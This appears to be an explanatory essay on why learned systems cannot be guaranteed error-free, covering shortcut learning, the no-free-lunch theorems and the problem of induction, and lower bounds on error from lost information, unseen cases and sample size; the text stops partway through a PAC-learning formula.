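# The limits of error-free learning: finite data, shortcut learning and targets set by human performance

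## Learned rules, generalisation and shortcuts

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a system learns a rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, rather than following one written by a programmer. These systems now filter email, transcribe speech, read medical scans and hold conversations. Their usefulness depends on generalisation, which means applying the rule learned from the training data to cases that were not in it.

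A finite set of examples does not determine the right answer for most possible cases, and a learned system works from a simplified description of even the cases it receives. It can therefore be wrong about anything the examples did not settle. One possible conclusion is that a learned system can never be free of error, so its makers should aim instead for fewer errors than people or the system now in use. Whether that follows depends largely on what counts as an error and which cases are included.

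### Fitting a rule and measuring its error

Take the simplest task, sorting inputs into classes. Ben-David (2024), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a set of lectures by a theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes it with a handful of symbols, which come down to these:

- S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)) is the training sample: m inputs x, each with its right answer y.
- D is the training distribution: the source that yields the examples, with the frequencies at which it yields them.
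- h is the rule that the learner returns. It gives an answer h(x) for every possible input x, including inputs outside S.

The rule then has a training error, which is the share of the sample it gets wrong, and a true error, which is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

L_S(h) = (number of i for which h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m

L_D(h) = probability that h(x) ≠ y, for a new pair (x, y) from D

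Fitting means searching a set of candidate rules for one with low training error. In a neural network, the candidates all share the same arrangement of simple arithmetic steps and differ only in the values of its adjustable numbers. Training starts from random values. A loss function scores how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to lower that score.

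Low training error is easy to achieve. Ben-David gives the example of a rule that stores the training sample, returns the stored answer for any input in it, and answers 0 for every other input. This rule has zero training error, but it is wrong on every new input whose correct answer is 1.

Developers therefore hold some examples back and test the rule on those. If the training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, the test is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and the share of mistakes estimates the true error. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, treat this as ordinary statistical sampling, so a perfect score does not establish an error rate of zero. A rule that fails on one input in a thousand will get through a test of 2,000 inputs without a mistake about one time in seven. Researchers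 also consider some problems finished before the error rate reaches zero. Current methods read the handwritten digits of MNIST, a long-serving test collection, with about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes in every 10,000 digits, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) the field regards it as essentially "solved".

All of this assumes that training data and future data come from the same distribution, as stated explicitly in lecture notes from MIT. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) judge that this assumption is rarely justified in real-world settings. When conditions change between training and use (a distribution shift), an i.i.d. test cannot detect the effect, because its examples come from the old conditions. An out-of-distribution test can, because its examples differ systematically from the training data. A rule's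 error rate therefore depends on the distribution it is used on, so calling a rule "error-free" means little without naming that distribution.

Even the i.i.d. test has become hard to arrange for models trained on text from the internet. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that evaluators do not know which texts such a model has already processed. A good score may partly reflect training material that closely resembled the test.

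### What the sample and the internal description leave out

Information about the world is lost at two points, one of which is the sample. A canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, each black or white, allows 2^40,000 pictures, a number about 12,000 digits long, and a training set may hold a few thousand of them. Most of those pictures are noise that nobody would want to classify, so the count overstates the problem. It matters more which features happen to be linked in the sample.

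A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces such links either to the world itself or to the way the data were collected. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird's appearance. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the background would help predict the answer even in a perfectly representative set of photographs. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, that link comes from how someone collected the pictures. A more representative sample would remove the link to the signature but not the link to the background.

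The other loss happens inside the system. A network converts each input into a series of internal descriptions, which are lists of numbers. Recognition depends on dropping detail along the way, such as the speaker's voice when the task is to recognise a word. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that if two inputs have the same description at one stage of a network that passes information in one direction only, no later stage can recover the difference between them.

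To find out what information a network's internal descriptions keep, researchers started from white noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural picture or sound. When the match was good, the later stages matched too, and the network gave the same answer. The researchers then asked people to sort the artificial pictures into 16 categories. For pictures matched at the latest stages of ten standard image networks, people did little better than chance, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Human senses also discard information (physically different lights can look the same colour), but evidently not the same information as these networks.

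Lost detail may also explain particular mistakes. In many models that answer questions about pictures, a small component called a connector converts the image part's output into a form the language part can process. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to undo this conversion and recorded where the reconstruction was poor. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, the model LLaVA answered 18 instead of 8, and the image patches showing the 8 were among the hardest to reconstruct. This is only suggestive, because the reconstruction network may have been too weak, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Discarding detail can even help. In another model, Qwen2.5-VL, the connector destroyed nearly 90% of the original ranking of which images were closest to each other. Yet when the connector's output was used to find similar bird photographs, the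 success rate within the five nearest images was 26.4%, compared with 11.7% for its input.

### Stars and moons

A small experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows how a rule can fit all the examples and still be the wrong rule. Each image showed a single star or moon on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. In 2,000 training images, a star appeared at a random spot in the top right or bottom left quarter. In another 2,000, a moon appeared in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify all of these images correctly. One uses the object's shape, as most people would. Another counts white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. A third uses only the object's location.

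A simple fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, on 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons placed anywhere on the canvas, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by their location.

More images from the same source would not have helped, because the location rule has a true error of exactly zero on the training distribution. Geirhos and colleagues similarly find that systematic biases in large real datasets persist even when the datasets grow much larger. They find this pattern in working systems whose inputs range from photographs of cows to chest X-rays.

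A second network did better, scoring 100% in both training and testing. It was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position, and it then averaged the results over the whole canvas, so its design kept it from relying on location. Its score does not show that it had learned shape, because the test randomised position but not size, and a rule that counts white pixels would also have passed. Only a test with randomised sizes could distinguish a shape rule from a pixel-counting rule.

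Geirhos and colleagues generalise the example into a scheme of four sets of rules, each contained in the one before it.

| Set of rules | What a rule must do to belong | A star-and-moon rule that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Training solutions | Get the training examples right | Look the image up among stored training images |
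| I.i.d. test solutions | Also get new examples from the training distribution right | Go by location, or count white pixels |
| Intended solution | Also work on out-of-distribution tests, as the designers wanted | Go by shape |

In these terms, a shortcut is a rule that does well on an i.i.d. test but fails out of distribution, where the intended rule still works. The white-pixel rule fails on the training data, and storing the images fails on an i.i.d. test, but a shortcut scores as well as the intended rule on both. Telling the two apart requires examples from a different distribution and a prior decision about which rule is intended, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a user who wants to sort bird pictures by habitat, for whom the background would be the relevant cue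 and the bird's own features the spurious one.

### Inductive bias

Location, shape and pixel count all fit the training images perfectly, so the images alone cannot explain why the network learned location. The explanation is its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. The two star-and-moon networks differed in architecture. The usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and the usual optimisers favour simple functions. "Simple" here means easy for that network to reach, which need not match what a person finds easy. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, noise also matters. If the relevant features are noisier in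 the data than the spurious ones, the shortcut can be the better predictor, and training will tend to settle on it.

Inductive bias is not a defect that one could remove, because a learner needs some bias to generalise at all. It does well when that bias happens to suit the problem. Ben-David illustrates the value of bias with rats, which quickly learn to avoid a food whose taste or smell preceded sickness by a few hours. When experimenters replaced the taste with a sound, the rats failed to make the connection. Noticing sounds, light, temperature and the time of day as well would not help a rat, because every meal would then be unusual in some respect and the rat could not tell which oddity to blame.

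### Three claims about error

Arguments about the limits of learning often merge three claims that call for different evidence.

The no-free-lunch theorems prove that for every learner there is some problem on which it fails. In the version that Hirata (2026) checked by computer in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, some other rule makes no errors on that same problem. The problem may differ from learner to learner, so the theorem does not show that there is one problem on which all learners fail.

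The theorem cannot establish whether a particular learner will err on a particular task, because the task may not be among those on which that learner fails. Whether it errs depends on whether the input contains enough information to determine the answer, how many examples there are, and how well the learner's bias suits the task. The convolutional network made no mistakes on 2,000 stars and moons, which is consistent with the theorem.

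The claim that a particular learner will err through a shortcut is narrower still. It requires that the learner relies on a cue with only a spurious link to the answer, and then meets cases where that link breaks. Many errors have other causes. For example, a rule that uses no shortcut will still sometimes misclassify a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A shortcut also need not produce errors. If the stars and moons had always appeared in the same corners as in training, the fully connected network would presumably have kept scoring close to 100%.

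At the end of their article, Geirhos and colleagues write that overcoming shortcut learning in its entirety "may potentially be impossible", though they expect any progress against it to be worthwhile. They offer no proof and hedge the claim twice, so it is better to treat it as a question than as a finding. Their own experiment rules out the strongest reading, that no shortcut can be removed completely, since changing the architecture eliminated the location shortcut. But they knew about that shortcut because they had built it into the data. Real data contain several shortcuts at once, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) starts from the observation that any set of corrections covers only some of them. We don't yet know whether anyone can remove shortcuts that nobody has listed in advance, or whether removing one just leads the model to learn another, as pixel counting may have replaced location.

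## The no-free-lunch theorems and the problem of induction

Nothing in the training images showed that location would stop working as a guide to stars and moons. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. In the 1990s computer scientists proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which are formal counterparts of the problem. The theorems support a narrower conclusion than the claim that no learned system can be free of error, though people sometimes cite them as proof of it.

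### Hume and Goodman

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reconstructs the classic argument of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume as a dilemma. Reasoning from experience relies on the principle that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because a pattern could break tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because extending nature's past uniformity to the future already assumes the principle.

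In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder by showing that even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still have to decide in what respects. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Projecting "green" leads us to expect that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, while projecting "grue" leads us to expect that they will be blue. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the respects in which the future is to resemble the past as a choice made before induction.

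An arithmetical example from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, brings the difficulty closer to machine learning. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and all sums wrap around at 19, as hours do at 12. A learner receives three examples: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Where does 0 go? Two of the rules that fit are

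f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The added product is zero at all three examples, so f₂ fits them as well as f₁ does, but it sends 0 to 9. In all, 19¹⁶ (about 288 quintillion) rules fit the examples, and the same number of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0.

Most people would call f₂ contrived, but the examples do not favour the family of straight lines, which includes f₁, over the family of cubics that begin x³ − 4x², which includes f₂. Each family has 361 members. A learner restricted to those cubics would do well if the truth were f₂ and badly if it were f₁, and the reverse holds for a learner restricted to straight lines. Someone could defend calling f₂ contrived by comparing the 361 straight lines with all 130,321 cubics, but that comparison depends on which family f₂ is assigned to.

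### Three breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald introduce the no-free-lunch theorems with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the previous mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A predictor specifies one guess for the first morning and one for each record that might exist later (T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN). That makes seven guesses with two options each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 predictors.

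The table gives the number of wrong guesses made by three of them. All three guess T on the first morning.

| History | Always guess T | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and so would the columns for the other 125 predictors. This is because any predictor's record of right and wrong guesses is enough to work out the history. The predictor's first guess is fixed, so whether it was right shows what the first morning was like. That determines the second guess, so the second morning can be worked out in the same way, and then the third. Each of the eight patterns of right and wrong guesses therefore belongs to exactly one history.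 One pattern has no mistakes, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

Every predictor thus has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in the last. If all eight histories count equally, the average error rate is 1/2 for everyone, including the person who always expects the opposite of what happened yesterday.

The same thing happens in classification tasks where the order of events doesn't matter. Suppose there are eight kinds of bowl, because a bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict the other two, which could turn out in four ways. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the remaining case.

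### The general theorems

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general result. Take any task with two classes and a finite number N of possible inputs, and let the sample size m be smaller than N. Count mistakes only on inputs outside the sample, and give every possible problem equal weight, which amounts to a uniform distribution over problems. Then for every learner A,

average of L_{D∖S}(A(S)) = 1/2

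Here A(S) is the rule that the learner returns for sample S, L_{D∖S} is the rule's true error on inputs outside S, and the average is over all problems and samples. Guessing by coin toss would give the same average error.

In their textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a different version that counts errors on all inputs and assumes no distribution over problems. For every learner and any sample size up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which the learner's expected true error is at least 1/4, while another learner makes no errors on it.

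The two versions are closely connected. If at least half the inputs are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average across tasks, its overall error averages at least a quarter, so its error on some task must be at least a quarter. The successful rival can be a learner that returns the correct rule for that task whatever data it receives.

### Whether every learner errs

Under the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner can still make no mistakes in use. In the oatmeal example, every predictor is perfect in one history, and "always guess T" is perfect for someone whose oatmeal is always good. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that failure on problems nobody wants to solve does no harm.

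The theorems also do little to explain shortcut learning. The textbook version draws training and test examples from the same distribution, so the failure it guarantees would show up in an i.i.d. test, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut passes such a test. Goldblum and colleagues likewise distinguish a learner's failures on out-of-distribution examples from the existence of tasks it cannot learn.

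The theorems also give no reason to expect more errors from machines than from people. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies them to scientists, treating each as a function from experimental data to theories. If one scientist predicts better than another in some possible universes, the other predicts better in the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that everyday or scientific reasoning is a fixed function of the data. If it is not, the theorems would not cover it, and so would not show that people make fewer errors than machines.

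Whether all learners are equivalent depends on the setting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. In some of these settings, for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so the methods are not all equivalent and none is best.

### The uniform distribution

The most common objection to the Wolpert-Schaffer theorem is that it weights all problems equally. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of one million 1s, after which the next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1 under the uniform distribution. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues concluded in 1995 that such a distribution describes a universe where learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising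 that all learners do equally badly there. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that our own world is "massively structured".

Wolpert anticipated the objection in 1996, arguing that a non-uniform distribution might just as easily favour a rival's algorithm as one's own, so anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the true distribution suits it. He also averaged over all possible distributions and again found that all algorithms perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that weighting all distributions equally needs as much defence as weighting all problems equally, and that Wolpert has not defended either.

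His 2020 account claims less for the uniform distribution, which he describes as a tool for proving things about other distributions and "in no sense" something he advocates. The main lesson he draws is that a learner's expected performance depends on alignment, or how well its way of generalising matches the problems it will actually meet. Knowing only that those problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't help in choosing an algorithm, because one also needs to know how they depart from uniformity. According to *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), however, the original theorem no longer holds once we know something more specific, that the distribution has low Rényi entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability), although a modified version still holds.

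Wolpert's favourite illustration of the theorems is cross-validation, a common method that compares several algorithms on held-out data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. He contrasts it with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the algorithm with the most errors. Averaged over all problems, the two methods perform equally well, so preferring cross-validation requires some assumption about the world. He observes that scientists debate most such assumptions but never this one.

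### Compressible data

Goldblum and colleagues try to describe the real distribution of problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a typical random string of that length does not, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. The probability that a random string has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), which for k = 20 is less than one in 500,000.

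Problems drawn from a uniform distribution are therefore almost all incompressible, and Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Give m examples random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p then has an average loss on those examples of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / m) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

The first term, ln C, is the loss from pure guessing, and c is a constant. If the classifier's size is bounded, the second term shrinks towards zero as m grows. With enough random labels, a classifier of limited size cannot even fit its training data.

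Real data have more structure than samples from a uniform distribution. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, a standard compression program, to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes. When they randomly shuffled the data first, the compressed file was 836.7 megabytes. If the reviews had come from a uniform distribution, the probability of compressing them as much as bzip2 did would have been below 10^(−1,292,913,987).

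That test concerns the inputs, but the theorems assume random labels, so the researchers' experiment on labels is more relevant. If a model gives the right label a high probability, that label can be stored in very few bits. Using trained networks this way, they compressed the labels of two standard photograph collections and of most of the tables they tried to well below the size of a plain list, even counting the bits needed to store the network.

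They also looked for a matching bias in the networks:

- They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images with one column per pixel, and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks suit photographs, in which neighbouring pixels belong together, but they still generalised well. An upper limit on error, calculated from how far each trained network could be compressed, came close to the error actually measured.
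- They gave versions of the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its shortest formula grew longer.
- They generated a million ten-digit binary sequences from GPT-2 models with random weights and no training at all. Repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 came up far more often than irregular ones. The untrained models could also continue simple sequences correctly more often than chance, although over all 1,024 possible sequences their accuracy has to average one half.

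These results are good evidence that the datasets people collect are nothing like uniform samples, and that networks have a bias suited to many of them. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build models, though they do not claim to have refuted the mathematics. In reply to earlier arguments of this kind, Wolpert had said that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems occur. A network biased towards simplicity can also fail to learn the intended rule, as happened in the star-and-moon experiment, where the network used location as a shortcut.

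### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald take another route. The theorems treat a learner as a function that takes data and nothing else, but many standard methods need a second input, which they call a model. In the simplest case it is the set H of candidate rules that the user is prepared to consider. Empirical risk minimisation, perhaps the most standard method of all, picks the rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. If H is finite and the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then on average the true error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most

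√( ln|H| / (2m) )

where |H| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the limit is about 2.6 percentage points, whatever the distribution. A perverse method that picked the rule with the most mistakes would come equally close to the worst rule in H. Once the user has settled on H, there is thus a good reason to prefer the first method to the second. A similar guarantee favours cross-validation over its opposite.

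The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it does not cover how good the best rule in H is. If H includes every possible rule, to avoid the risk that its best rule is poor, the limit can become worse than guessing. With N possible inputs and two classes, there are 2^N rules, and a sample half the size of N gives a limit of about 0.83. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) derives the textbook theorem from a more general form of the same fact, which is that the set of all rules has infinite VC dimension, meaning that its rules can label arbitrarily large collections of inputs in every possible way.

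Wolpert does not accept that guarantees like these settle the matter, because they hold the problem fixed and average over samples, whereas a user has one known sample and an unknown problem. But he also allows that, of two methods that perform equally well on average, one might beat the other by a wide margin on some problems and never lose by as much on any. He speculates that this could eventually justify cross-validation.

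The choice of H still needs a justification. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Hume was wrong to move from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every inductive inference needs". If Sober is right, nobody has to defend the uniformity of nature as a whole, and the assumptions behind a particular piece of work are easier to examine. But these assumptions usually rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this regress leads back to Hume's problem.

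The account also fits neural networks badly. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image collection with random ones and found that standard networks could still fit them almost perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the set of rules such a network can reach must therefore be too large for the usual guarantees to have any content. Yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are genuine, so the explanation must lie in which of the many perfectly fitting rules training arrives at.

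### Simplicity, experience and universal prediction

Many researchers, including Goldblum and colleagues, believe that training finds simple rules and that simple rules generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn dispute the second claim and know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule with its success on new cases. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a set of rules, and a small set of complicated rules has the same guarantee as a small set of simple ones. Limits on error based on compression, like those Goldblum and colleagues calculated, are tight only if compressible rules fit the data, which is an assumption about the problem.

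Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a hypothesis. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) shows that one can put any finite set of hypotheses in any order of simplicity by choosing a suitable general-purpose programming language. This is Goodman's problem again, since "grue" is a simpler word than "green" for someone who grew up with it.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past success cannot by itself justify a bias. Even if a learner has the complete solutions to all its earlier problems, guessing what the next problem will be like is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. In their toy version of evolution, each creature is born with a fixed rule for the numbers from 0 to 18 and survives a day only if its rule gives the right answer to that day's question. If the original population contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the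 survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection produces useful rules only if they were more common than others from the start.

Their own proposal is a form of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that combines the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They measure length relative to the information the learner already has, and they prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that it has further information about the data built into it. But no computer can carry out the method exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof, due in essence to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, one can build a sequence by always writing next a digit to which the predictor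 gives a probability of one half or less. Another program can generate that sequence, and so predict it perfectly, but the original predictor never learns to predict it.

Sterkenburg disagrees with Ebtekar and colleagues about whether the unreachable ideal is a useful guide to real systems, but they agree that any learner people can build must start with a bias that does not come from its data. This follows from the proof that no learner working from data alone succeeds on every problem that some learner can solve.

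## How much error a task forces on any learner

The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner does badly on some problem, but a developer usually has one task and wants to know how low the error on it can go. That depends on what the input leaves out, which cases the sample missed, how large the sample is, and whether anyone is trying to cause mistakes.

### Lost information

A system often works from a description r(x) of a scene x, such as a camera image or a code computed from one. Since the system cannot tell apart scenes with the same description, it does best to give the likeliest answer for each description, and it is then wrong whenever a different answer is true. The error of any rule is therefore at least

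average of [ 1 − P(likeliest answer, given r(x)) ]

where the average is over scenes, weighted by how often they occur. This is the irreducible error, or Bayes error, for a system that receives only r(x). The same formula, with the input itself in place of a description, appears in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), which proposes raising the Bayes error of data on purpose so that other people's models cannot learn from it.

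Suppose a driving system's camera produces a certain code in 1% of scenes, and 20% of those scenes contain a pedestrian. The most likely answer is "no pedestrian", which is wrong in 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of all scenes. If each scene gets one label, this code alone forces an error rate of at least 0.2%. More training data would only make the estimate of the 20% more precise. A better sensor could remove the error by giving the two kinds of scene different codes. If the answer is still random when the whole scene is known, as with a future coin toss, neither more data nor a better sensor would help.

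The 0.2% figure weights all mistakes equally, but every mistake here is a missed pedestrian. A system that always answered "pedestrian" for this code would miss none of these pedestrians but would be wrong in 0.8% of scenes. If it could hand all scenes with this code to someone else, it would make no mistakes on them.

For real tasks nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and estimates of them can mislead. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A later project, CIFAR-10H, collected labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test pictures. On a two-class version of the task, the Bayes error estimated from disagreement among these labels was higher than the 0.05% error of an actual neural network.

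Having only 50 labels per picture cannot explain this, because Ushio and colleagues prove that too few labels make the estimate too low on average. They point instead to a difference in labelling. The original CIFAR-10 labels belong to full-size photographs, which were found by searching for the class names and then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H volunteers saw only the shrunken versions. Their disagreement partly reflects what people can make out in a blurry picture, and the pixels may still contain enough information for a network to recover the label.

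A learner can also score above the theoretical maximum by luck, because that maximum applies only to expected accuracy. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) contains tasks, on subjects such as peer review and credit risk, in which the exact probability of each outcome is known. Even on these tasks, accuracy measured on one sampled outcome per case can exceed the maximum.

### Unseen cases

Now suppose that the input identifies every case perfectly, but the answers follow no pattern. There are 1,000 equally likely cases, and a coin toss decided which of two labels each one has. The learner knows the label of any case it has seen and can only guess the others. The chance that t random examples all miss a given case is (1 − 1/1,000)^t, so

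expected error = ½ × 0.999^t

This gives an error of about 18% after 1,000 examples and 0.34% after 5,000. A learner needs about 7,500 random examples on average to see every case, at which point the error is zero. Developers who could choose which cases to label would need only 1,000.

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of the cases absent from it. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) gives its expected value as the sum of p(1 − p)^t over all cases, where p is the probability of each case and t is the number of examples in the sample. In the example, this is 37% when t is 1,000, and half of that becomes error.

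A developer rarely knows these probabilities, or even how many kinds of case exist. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Their estimate of the missing mass is

(number of cases that occur exactly once in the sample) / t

The estimate works because an example set aside at random would be new to a learner that had only the rest exactly when its case occurs once in the sample. With 1,000 equally likely cases and 1,000 examples, about 368 cases occur once, so the estimate is 36.8%, which agrees with the formula. Biologists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

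The estimate's absolute error is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case expected squared error of about 0.61/t for t examples, so with 1,000 examples the estimate is typically within 2.5 percentage points. An error of that size makes the estimate much less useful when the missing mass is a small fraction of a percent. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator has a reliably small relative error for every distribution, as reported in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

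### Rare cases and memorisation

The error fell quickly in the example because all the cases were equally likely. Berend and Kontorovich work out how much worse unequal frequencies can be. If one of the 1,000 cases makes up 80% of inputs and the other 999 have a probability of 1 in 5,001 each, the missing mass after 5,000 examples is still about 7.3%, compared with 0.67% when all cases are equally likely. With coin-toss labels, the expected error is about 3.7% instead of 0.34%. For the worst distribution at each sample size t, the missing mass falls only in proportion to 1/t. If there are infinitely many cases, it can fall arbitrarily slowly.

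Real collections of images and text tend to have long tails, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an example based on Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, about the same share of future inputs will be of kinds missing from the sample. If there are ten equally common labels, guesses on those inputs will be wrong nine times in ten, which gives an overall error of about 15% and matches Feldman's figure for the best achievable error. With ten times as many examples, 2.4% of inputs would still be of unseen kinds. If all kinds were equally common, the same increase would reduce that share from 37% to 0.005%.

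A learner can do worse than this by ignoring examples that look like exceptions. A lone example may come from a kind so rare that it will hardly matter again, or from one that accounts for about one in 50,000 future inputs. The learner can't tell which from the sample, and Feldman proves that it has to fit both kinds to get close to the best possible error. In the Zipf example, fitting none of the lone examples would raise the error by about 7 percentage points.

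Feldman counts a label as memorised if the trained system gets it right but would probably have got it wrong without that example in its training data. Some privacy-preserving training methods limit this memorisation, which can lower accuracy considerably. In one comparison that Feldman cites, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 92.8% with ordinary training and 82.7% with a privacy-preserving method.

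The proof assumes that a learner cannot work out the label of a rare kind from the other kinds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents evidence that a learner can combine memorised rare examples to handle new combinations. When a learner can do this, the missing mass overstates the error.

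More data removes this source of error, but slowly, and collecting rare cases deliberately is quicker than sampling at random. A better sensor would help only if it revealed a pattern that connected the cases. The number of examples that occur only once is also used to derive a lower bound on the errors of language models.

### Sample size and PAC learning

Rare cases also explain the best-known lower bound on how many examples learning requires. It applies to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a definition that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. The user again chooses a set H of candidate rules, this time one that contains the true rule. A PAC learner must return a rule with error at most ε (the "approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ (the "probably"), whichever rule in H is true and however the inputs are distributed.

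A learner has to be allowed some chance of failure and some error because its sample is random. A sample of 1,000 examples could, by bad luck, consist of the same example 1,000 times, so no learner can be guaranteed to succeed every time. Even a typical sample of that size will almost certainly miss a case with a probability of one in a billion, so zero error can't be guaranteed either.

The size of H enters through its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, d is 3. The number of examples m that any PAC learner needs is at least

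c × ( d/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε )

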